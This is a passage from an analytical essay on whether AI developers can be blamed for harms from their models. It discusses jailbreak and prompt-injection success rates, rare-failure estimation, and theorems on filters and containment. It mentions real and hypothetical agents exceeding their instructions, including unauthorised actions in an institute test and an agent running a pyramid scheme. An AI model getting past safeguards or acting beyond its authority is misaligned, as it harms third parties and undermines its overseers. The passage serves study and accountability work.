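Researchers met an older form of this problem in image networks. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel a photograph. If f(x) is the label that the network gives to image x, an adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which

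f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the list of pixel changes and ‖δ‖ is its size, for instance the largest change to any one pixel. The limit ε is small enough that the picture still shows the same thing, so the label should not change.

Tiny changes can matter because there are so many pixels. Suppose the tomato sorter multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results, and calls the tomato ripe if the total is above zero. An unripe tomato scores −1. If somebody shifts every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and always in the direction that raises the total, the score rises by

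10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.

The total is now 1, so the sorter accepts the tomato. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the total by only about 0.02. Dust on the camera would almost never cause this error, and a tester who added random noise would not find it. Deep networks are more complicated than a single sum, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they are similar enough to one to have the same weakness.

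An error rate measured on ordinary inputs therefore gives little information about how a network will perform against someone who searches for its mistakes. The same applies to language models. A jailbreak rewords a request without changing its substance, and the model no longer refuses. Language models are harder to defend in one respect, because text has no obvious counterpart to ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. An attacker can send any message the system accepts, however long or strange.

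### How well safeguards hold

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests, in every system it had tested. However, the effort needed had risen sharply. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than 7 hours for another released six months later. A novice would presumably need far longer.

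The effort needed to find a jailbreak has not risen for every system. In 2026 the institute's researchers needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a news site. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such methods spread, the time experts need to find a jailbreak may become a poor measure of safety.

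FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured robustness in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it describes running the same attacks against four leading models and estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives these results:

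| Model | Successes in 1,000 random attacks | Successes in 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. The zeros for the other two models don't prove that they are secure. If one random attack in 400 worked, 1,000 attempts would still all fail about 8% of the time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, therefore gives the cost for those models as a statistical lower bound. FAR.AI also withheld some of its attacks from the test, and its figures assume an attacker who makes little effort.

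Conversations can expose weaknesses that single requests miss. Cisco, which sells security products, compared the two on 15 models (Help Net Security, *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026). Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single requests and 73% of the time with sustained attempts. The rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's models. One of Amazon's models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single requests. Attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time, but only about half as often with its reasoning mode on. A developer who tests a model in one setting may therefore know little about how it behaves in another.

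Most jailbreak attempts fail. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, about one for every 29 attempts. But every model failed some of the time, and an attacker may need only one success.

The UK AI Security Institute found almost no link between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. The amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered most, and simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some systems.

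### Who intends the harm

Premise 2 also has to hold for whoever wrote the adversarial input, but a jailbreaking user knows what he is asking for. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) treats this case as straightforward under criminal law because the criminal user acted with intent and is liable. He cites hackers who jailbroke Claude in 2025 and used it to attack about thirty organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Police may never find such people, but by Löhr's test that doesn't create a responsibility gap.

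The case is harder if the model goes further than the user wanted. Suppose a man jailbreaks an agent to flood a rival's shop with fake orders, and it also wipes a hospital's records. Krook thinks the user would usually be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw that it might happen, but not for an unrelated crime that he didn't foresee. The man still seems morally at fault for the second crime, because he disabled the safeguards that might have prevented it, and that is enough to defeat premise 3.

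Someone other than the user can also attack an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages and documents it reads, as the landlord did in the letter to the housing chatbot. Neither the developer nor the tenant wanted the result. The landlord is to blame, but the developer and the charity may be too if they ignored a known risk. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which hidden instructions compromised the best model 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and the worst 94.3%. A charity that chose the worst model and let it send letters unchecked would find it hard to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable.

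Accidents are more promising for defenders of the gap, because nobody intends the harm. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to make lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people who don't realise what they are working for. The user returns weeks later and is horrified. Krook concludes that nobody is liable, since the user didn't intend the crime and the developer didn't foresee it.

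This conclusion depends on his focus on crimes that require intent. People can also be blamed for carelessness, and someone who gives an agent a credit card and a vague instruction and then ignores it for weeks has been careless. The agent's developer may have been careless too. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. After incidents like that, a developer can't easily claim to be surprised that an agent exceeded its instructions. But a well-tested agent with a cautious user might still cause harm by exceeding its instructions, and that case would support premise 2 much better than any jailbreak does.

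### Whether the user's act excuses the developer

A developer might argue that when a user jailbreaks a model, only the user is to blame. Lawyers sometimes say that a free and deliberate act by another person breaks the chain of causation between earlier conduct and the harm. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs someone, we blame the buyer, not the shop. As Krook presents the argument, the developer installed safeguards and the user bypassed them. He compares this to product liability in the United States, where an injured person must prove that nobody substantially altered the product after it was sold.

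The comparison fits a model whose parameters someone has altered. It fits an ordinary jailbreak less well, because the user leaves the product unchanged and uses it as intended, by typing a message.

The developer also differs from the knife seller in having a duty to guard against misuse. Suppose a locksmith fits a lock that opens with any key, and a burglar walks in. The burglar is guilty, but the locksmith can't use the burglar's choice as an excuse, because the lock was meant to stop people who make that choice. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, a wrongful act likewise doesn't end liability for negligence if the risk of that act is what made the conduct negligent. A developer installs safeguards because it expects people to try to misuse the model, so their misuse is a poor excuse for bad safeguards. It may be a good excuse if the safeguards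 were as strong as anyone could reasonably ask.

Krook agrees that a developer who foresaw an attack and took no precautions could be negligent, but he notes that the common law is reluctant to punish people for failing to act. Courts have convicted a passenger who could have stopped a dangerous driver, but Krook argues that a developer isn't in the passenger seat when a user is typing. This holds for a developer who has published its model's parameters. A company that runs the model on its own servers and checks each request before the model answers is in a position much closer to the passenger's.

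A developer may have a better excuse if the jailbreak gave the attacker nothing new. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The system's most important criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Anthropic illustrates a similar scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

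A developer's excuse that an attacker could have found the same information elsewhere works if the information is in any library, but it is weaker if the attacker could have got it only by jailbreaking another company's model. If every developer could excuse itself by pointing to its competitors' weak safeguards, none would have to improve its own.

### How much control is enough

"The developer cannot control the model" may mean that some input will always get past the safeguards. Anthropic accepts that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and a later section discusses proofs that no filter is perfect. A developer could prevent every jailbreak by making the model refuse everything, so complete control is probably impossible in principle only if the model must remain useful. We don't require complete control in other cases, such as when we judge a bank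 blameless for a robbery even though no vault is unbreakable.

The events of June 2026 show what such a standard would mean in practice. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted the model, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way to make it search for software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone. It objected that recalling models whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. In its own tests, weaker models could do everything the report described. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

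A more reasonable standard is adequate control, which makes misuse difficult enough to justify releasing the model. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard requires only defences that other developers already use, so a developer that falls short of it can't claim that better control was infeasible. Meeting the standard is weaker evidence of adequate control, because FAR.AI designed it as a minimum. Some developers have arguably achieved adequate control against low-effort attacks, but nobody has yet shown that they have achieved it against patient experts.

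Developers can also gain more control by spending more. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on its cybersecurity safeguards and accepted that the safeguards would block many more harmless requests. Matthias excused the rural clinic that could not find a pathologist, but a wealthy company that spends too little on safeguards could have had more control and chose not to pay for it.

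Spending on defences helps less once a developer has published a model's parameters, because it can't repair or recall the copies. Controlling them is infeasible, so any blame attaches to the decision to publish. The problem will probably grow. The UK AI Security Institute expects a given level of ability to become cheaper to build over time, which puts it within reach of developers with little money for defences. It thinks strong safeguards on today's leading models mainly give others time to prepare.

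## Predictable rates and unpredictable single outputs

Even a developer that could block every jailbreak and anticipate every change in the law would not know exactly how its chatbot will answer the next tenant, because software picks each token of the reply at random. Defenders of premise 2 can argue that no amount of care would let the developer foresee that answer. But the randomness is a setting that people choose, and developers can often estimate how many failures to expect.

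### From scores to a random draw

Before each token of a reply, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain how software turns these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The exponential function, exp, turns any score into a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Whoever runs the model can choose the temperature, T.

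Their example is a customer-service agent deciding how to handle a refund request. It has four options, each a single token for simplicity.

| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask the customer a question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Refuse the request | −1.0 | 0.0008 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

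The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.637 selects the first option, a number between 0.637 and 0.839 selects the second, and so on. A draw of 0.99 makes the agent refuse the refund.

Nobody decided to refuse this customer, but someone chose the temperature, and raising it from 0.5 to 2 makes a refusal about a hundred times as likely. The deployer could also limit the software to the three most likely tokens, and then the agent would never refuse at this step.

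The more steps a task has, the more likely the agent is to make an unusual choice at one of them, as with the errors in the ten-step attack described earlier.

### Variation at temperature zero

The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software instead picks the highest-scoring token every time. This should produce the same reply to the same prompt, but often it doesn't. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

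In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the variation by giving an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", after which the replies diverged further.

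The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of each number. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back down to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. The order of addition therefore affects the result. Servers process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which they add numbers, so a user's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service.

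These differences are tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they hardly affect probabilities near 0 or 1 and most affect those between about 0.2 and 0.8. But if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the reply then builds on the new choice.

Engineers can remove this variation. When Thinking Machines Lab made its software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the same approach took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version in another program for running models. A company that doesn't accept this slowdown can't claim that identical replies were impossible.

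### Repeating a run and predicting it

A computer usually gets its random draws from a pseudo-random number generator, a procedure that calculates a sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that a run is reproducible, even with random sampling, if the operator keeps the model, prompt, settings, seed and numerical conditions the same.

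This is useful after something has gone wrong. If the housing charity has kept these records, an investigator can rerun the conversation, confirm that the chatbot gave the wrong deadline, and change one detail at a time to see what made the difference. Agents are harder to rerun because reusing the seed doesn't restore web pages or databases that have since changed, so the operator also has to record what the agent's tools returned.

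Being able to reproduce a reply doesn't let the developer predict it, however. To find out which reply a given prompt and seed will produce, the developer has to run the model on them, which generates the reply itself. Nobody can generate all the replies in advance either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts only 20 tokens long. Predicting a particular reply before the user has written the prompt is therefore infeasible, though possible in principle.

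But the charity could have someone check each reply before the user reads it, since it answers thirty questions a day about evictions. A company that handles billions of messages could not do this, though it can check them with software and have people review the ones most likely to cause harm.

Turning off the randomness doesn't make the replies correct either. Suppose the chatbot's answer depends on one token, the day of the month, and the model gives the right day a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. At temperature 0, every tenant who asks that question gets the right date, but if the probabilities were reversed, every tenant would get the wrong one. The chatbot would then be consistent, but the charity still wouldn't know which questions it always gets wrong.

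For the same reason, tests at temperature 0 can mislead a developer whose product runs at temperature 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one reply per request at temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

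### Dice, insurance and side effects

Someone who throws a die 6,000 times will usually get between 940 and 1,060 sixes, but nobody can predict which throws they will be. An insurer with 100,000 houses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down this year, can expect between 80 and 120 fires and set its premiums accordingly. A drug company may know that one patient in 10,000 will have a severe reaction without knowing which one.

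The housing chatbot with a 1% error rate, described earlier, seems to be a similar case. If its errors are independent, about 9,800 to 10,200 of its next million replies will be wrong.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a die has the same six faces on every throw, whereas the questions people ask a chatbot change over time, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million replies. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which isn't typical, the estimate was 19%. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have underestimated the rate for that rewording by a factor of about 200,000.

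Unlike dice players, users can also adapt to make the outcome they want more likely. A person who wants a forbidden answer can keep asking, like the jailbreaking users described earlier, and then tell others which wording worked. Insurers face a milder version of this problem when owners burn down their own houses.

Finally, every copy of a model has the same flaws, so errors in different places may not be independent. They can affect many users at once, as a flood affects every house in a valley. Suppose the chatbot's 1% error rate comes from a single type of question that it always gets wrong, such as those about eviction notices sent by email. If landlords switch to email, the rate could rise to 30% within weeks at every charity that uses the model. The developer can check for this by asking each test question many times, to see whether the errors are scattered randomly across all questions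 or concentrated in the 1% of questions that the model always gets wrong.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, drawn at random from the messages that users really send, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean test at least one time in 20 is the solution of

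(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0003.

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n tests without a failure is 3/n.

OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If, for illustration, each of them sent one message a week, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 360,000 failures every week. The table shows how many tests it takes to lower this number.

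| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures a week the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,600 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,200 |
| 3.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million or higher takes about 3 million tests with no failures. If one test fails, ruling out that rate takes about 4.7 million tests. The true rate may be far lower than one in a million, or even zero, but these tests cannot show that.

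*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that happens once in a million messages happens about 2,500 times a day.

A large company can afford to generate 3 million replies, but it also has to judge them. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 25 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use another model as the judge, and if that model overlooks a certain kind of failure, the test will show no such failures even if they are common.

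### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without millions of tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a test that finds no failures looks much the same whether the true rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They gave random text to tiny models of one, two and four layers and estimated how often each model would output a particular token at temperature 0. The tokens they studied appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion runs. To learn the true rates, they ran each model about 4 billion times on each type of text. They allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost never have found a single case.

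The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which samples in a way that makes the rare event common and then scales the count down to correct for this. Another method works without finding any examples of the event. It takes the network's internal values just before its final choice in each of n runs, splits each run's values into two parts, and recombines parts from different runs to make n² artificial runs. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

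Wu and Hilton think such methods may be useful where searching for an example is hopeless. They cite SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 bits. Anyone can estimate that a random text will produce a chosen result about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries, although nobody can feasibly find such a text.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often estimates zero for the rarest tokens because its search finds nothing, while recombining tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted their estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, recombining could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer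 worried about a catastrophe may reasonably prefer a method that usually overestimates the risk.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, made forecasts for full-size models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each test question, they estimated the probability p that a reply would contain something harmful, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. Much of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so they fitted a straight line to the top ten:

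log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p).

Here one question in n has a probability of at least p of producing a harmful reply, and a and b are constants. Every tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent of p by the same proportion. Suppose one question in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for one question in 10,000 and about 10⁻³·⁴ for one in 100,000. A developer who has tested 1,000 questions and seen no harm should therefore expect one question in 100,000 to produce a harmful reply about once in 2,400 attempts.

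When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. If a company forecasts 1,200 failures a week, the true number could be anywhere from 120 to 12,000 even when the forecast is within a factor of ten.

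Their forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, but forecasts for a popular chatbot may need to cover a million times as many. They also drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, so the method assumes that what users ask will not change.

Angell and colleagues improved the estimate of p for a single question. They altered the model's internal values to make it more willing to give harmful answers, sampled from this altered model, and corrected for the difference. Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The estimate for the original is

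(100/500) × (1/2,000) = 0.0001.

An ordinary sample of 500 would have missed a failure this rare about 95% of the time. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling and required only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. But the comparison sample had only 10,000 replies per question, too few to confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion.

They also used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to reliably predict the worst risk among the other 70%. This was easier than the task Jones and colleagues attempted, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained rewordings of the same requests.

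Liu and colleagues' method does not change the original model. Their software pauses partway through generating a batch of replies, copies the ones that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. To keep the estimate correct, it divides a copied reply's weight among its copies. For example, a reply that counted for 1/100 of the total might become four that count for 1/400 each. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average even if the software is bad at spotting replies heading towards harm, although a single estimate may then be far off.

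Both methods require access to the model's internal values. The developer has this access, as does anyone who downloads an open model, but a charity that rents a chatbot over the internet usually doesn't. The charity so depends on the developer to measure rare failures and report the results.

### The number and the kind

A developer can estimate how often a failure occurs if it can describe the failure, recognise it in a reply and test with inputs like those users will send. The estimate can be accurate for common failures. For failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests, it may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it is still accurate enough to distinguish a handful of failures a week from a hundred thousand.

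These methods can estimate the rate of a failure only if someone has already thought of it, however many replies the developer samples. Wu and Hilton had to choose a token, Jones and colleagues a list of dangerous substances, and Angell and colleagues a judge with a definition of harm. This limit supports Premise 2 more than the random draw does, which only prevents the developer from predicting which user will be affected.

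Large developers have the least reason to be surprised by rare failures. If a failure happens once in a million replies, a charity that sends 10,000 replies a year has about a 1% chance of seeing it each year and may reasonably be surprised if it does. A company that sends a billion replies a week should expect about a thousand such failures every week. A later section discusses whether that knowledge is enough to make the company blameworthy for any one of them.

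## What impossibility theorems show about prediction and control

Most of the obstacles described so far exist because methods are too expensive or haven't been invented yet, so they may shrink. However, some researchers claim to have proved that no method could ever predict or control certain systems. If such a proof covered today's deep networks, the impossibility in premise 2 would be of the highest grade, and the excuse would be permanent.

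### Questions that no program can answer

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some computer program answers it correctly for every input and always finishes. "Is this whole number even?" is decidable, because a program only has to check the last digit. A question is undecidable if no such program exists.

The halting problem, the best-known undecidable question, is whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Running the program answers the question only if it stops. A program still running after a year may stop the next day or never. The rule described earlier, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds 1, has reached 1 from every starting number anyone has tried, but nobody has proved that it always will.

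Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program existed, called Checker. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If Checker's result is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts. Checker is wrong in this case, so no such program can exist.

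The proof shows that every checker fails on some program. It does not show that any particular program is unpredictable.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. For example, nobody can write a tool that always determines correctly whether any given login program accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as its length. It also doesn't cover what a program does in its first million steps, which anyone can check by running it for that long.

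### Whether a program will harm people

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. The paper defines containing such a machine as stopping it when there is reason to predict it will harm people and letting it act otherwise. That requires a way to determine whether a program will do harm.

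No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Given any program and input, one can write a new program that runs the original in isolation and then opens a dam above a town. The new program harms people if and only if the original stops, so an algorithm that always detected harm correctly would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

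This covers programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and may receive any input. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk object that engineers want to predict particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but anyone can learn to prove Pythagoras' theorem. The researchers add that engineers could build even a very capable machine so that it does not run arbitrary programs. They also warn that a program may be predictable in principle and still surprise everyone in practice.

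A machine that runs arbitrary programs can still be controlled. A web browser runs whatever programs a website sends it. Its makers cannot predict what every program will do, so they restrict each program's access to things such as the files on the user's computer. These restrictions sometimes have flaws, but the makers can find and fix a flaw without solving the halting problem.

*The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the researchers, describes the result as showing that control "would not be possible". The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues supports a weaker claim. They write that, in the best case, people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Such an error rate is compatible with adequate control.

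According to Yuan (2021), Manuel Alfonseca also compares the problem to controlling a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can do that, yet we sometimes blame an employer for what an employee does, for instance if the employer ignored complaints about the employee.

### Why no filter is perfect

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved a theorem about the filters that developers put around language models. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts and a filter as a program that blocks or passes each output. An exact filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

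One half of the proof is easy. If a program can decide whether any text is forbidden, that program can serve as the filter.

To prove the other half, we assume that an exact filter exists. Given any text, we can run the model on every possible prompt with every possible random seed, in a fixed order, until it produces exactly that text. The search must eventually succeed because the model can produce every text. It might take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability only requires that it finish. We then run the filter on the text and the prompt that produced it, and because the filter is exact, its output is correct. This procedure decides the policy for any text, so an undecidable policy cannot have an exact filter.

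A filter for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made finitely many, engineers could add a list of corrections and obtain an exact filter, which can't exist for such a policy. Randomness doesn't help, because every randomized filter is wrong at least half the time on some output.

Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on what the policy forbids:

| Forbidden outputs | Is an exact filter possible? |
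|---|---|
| Texts that contain a phrase from a list | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that would carry out a harmful action within a million steps | Yes |
| Programs that would ever carry out a harmful action | No |

Developers care most about outputs that help a person do harm. Amer and colleagues prove a result about harmful instructions too, but it applies only to an imaginary recipient who carries out every instruction perfectly and has unlimited time and memory. They note that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion". A rule such as "never help anyone build a weapon" is also too vague to be decidable or undecidable until someone defines it.

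They are equally careful about what the theorem means in practice. It counts mistakes but does not measure how often users will meet them. Suppose a long but finite list of texts accounts for all but one in a million of a chatbot's replies. A filter that passed the permitted texts on the list and blocked everything else would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block a reply less than once in a million times. Such a filter exists for every policy, although the theorem gives no way to build it. A low average error rate is less reassuring if an attacker is choosing the outputs.

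Exact control is also possible if the harm is an action that software can observe and stop. If the housing charity does not want its chatbot to send letters without approval, a monitor can block every "send" command until staff approve it, so the charity doesn't need to predict whether the chatbot will try. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling agents' actions over judging in advance the text that requests them. Their method cannot help if the harm lies in what the letter says, because the monitor would then have to judge the text.

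Amer and colleagues conclude that it is an ethical failure to promise a perfect filter and a moral failure to use its impossibility to escape responsibility. They do not claim to have proved this, but argue that somebody still has to choose which errors to tolerate. They recommend writing that choice down as an acceptable error rate for a stated use and a stated attacker. Blocking more is not always safer. A chatbot that refused every question about eviction would never give a tenant the wrong date, but a tenant with nobody else to ask might miss her deadline.

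The theorem therefore weakens the developer's excuse in one respect, because a developer who knows that every filter for a policy makes mistakes can foresee that their own will too.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the model itself instead of a filter around it. They describe its output as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

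P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good,

where α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α small. Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero and the two parts differ enough in what they write, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as its bad part.

Suppose the bad part's initial weight, α, is one in a million, and a user writes sentences that are each ten times as probable under the bad part as under the good one. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by ten. After six sentences the two parts have about equal weight, and after nine the bad part outweighs the good one by about 1,000 to 1. If α were one in a billion, the user would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

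The result depends on how well the mixture describes real models. Wolf and colleagues found some support for their assumptions in Meta's LLaMA models. The formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a model could produce any text unless the software excludes unlikely tokens. But a model that could produce a single cruel sentence does not necessarily contain a component that would keep producing cruel text. The prompt that the theorem proves to exist might also be longer than the model accepts, and the theorem does not cover safeguards outside the model.

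With those reservations, the theorem offers an explanation for the jailbreaks that testers keep finding. Training that only makes a behaviour rare does not protect against someone who is trying to elicit it. Since that person usually intends the result, the theorem does more to explain why developers need other safeguards than to show that nobody is to blame.

### An attempt to prove the gap itself

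Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) go further in *The Accountability Horizon* and claim to prove that responsibility sometimes cannot be assigned at all. They consider groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop, as when a doctor reviews a program's recommendation and her decision affects the program's next one.

They require four things of any legitimate way of assigning responsibility:

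1. Only those who causally contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share is more than negligible.
4. The shares add up to 1.

An agent's autonomy, in the relevant sense, is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the AI agents in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares add up to at most

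n × (1 − Λ),

which is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. In their example of a trading firm, the loop has three members and Λ is 0.621. The shares can add up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, so full allocation is possible. If Λ rises to 0.7, they can add up to only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

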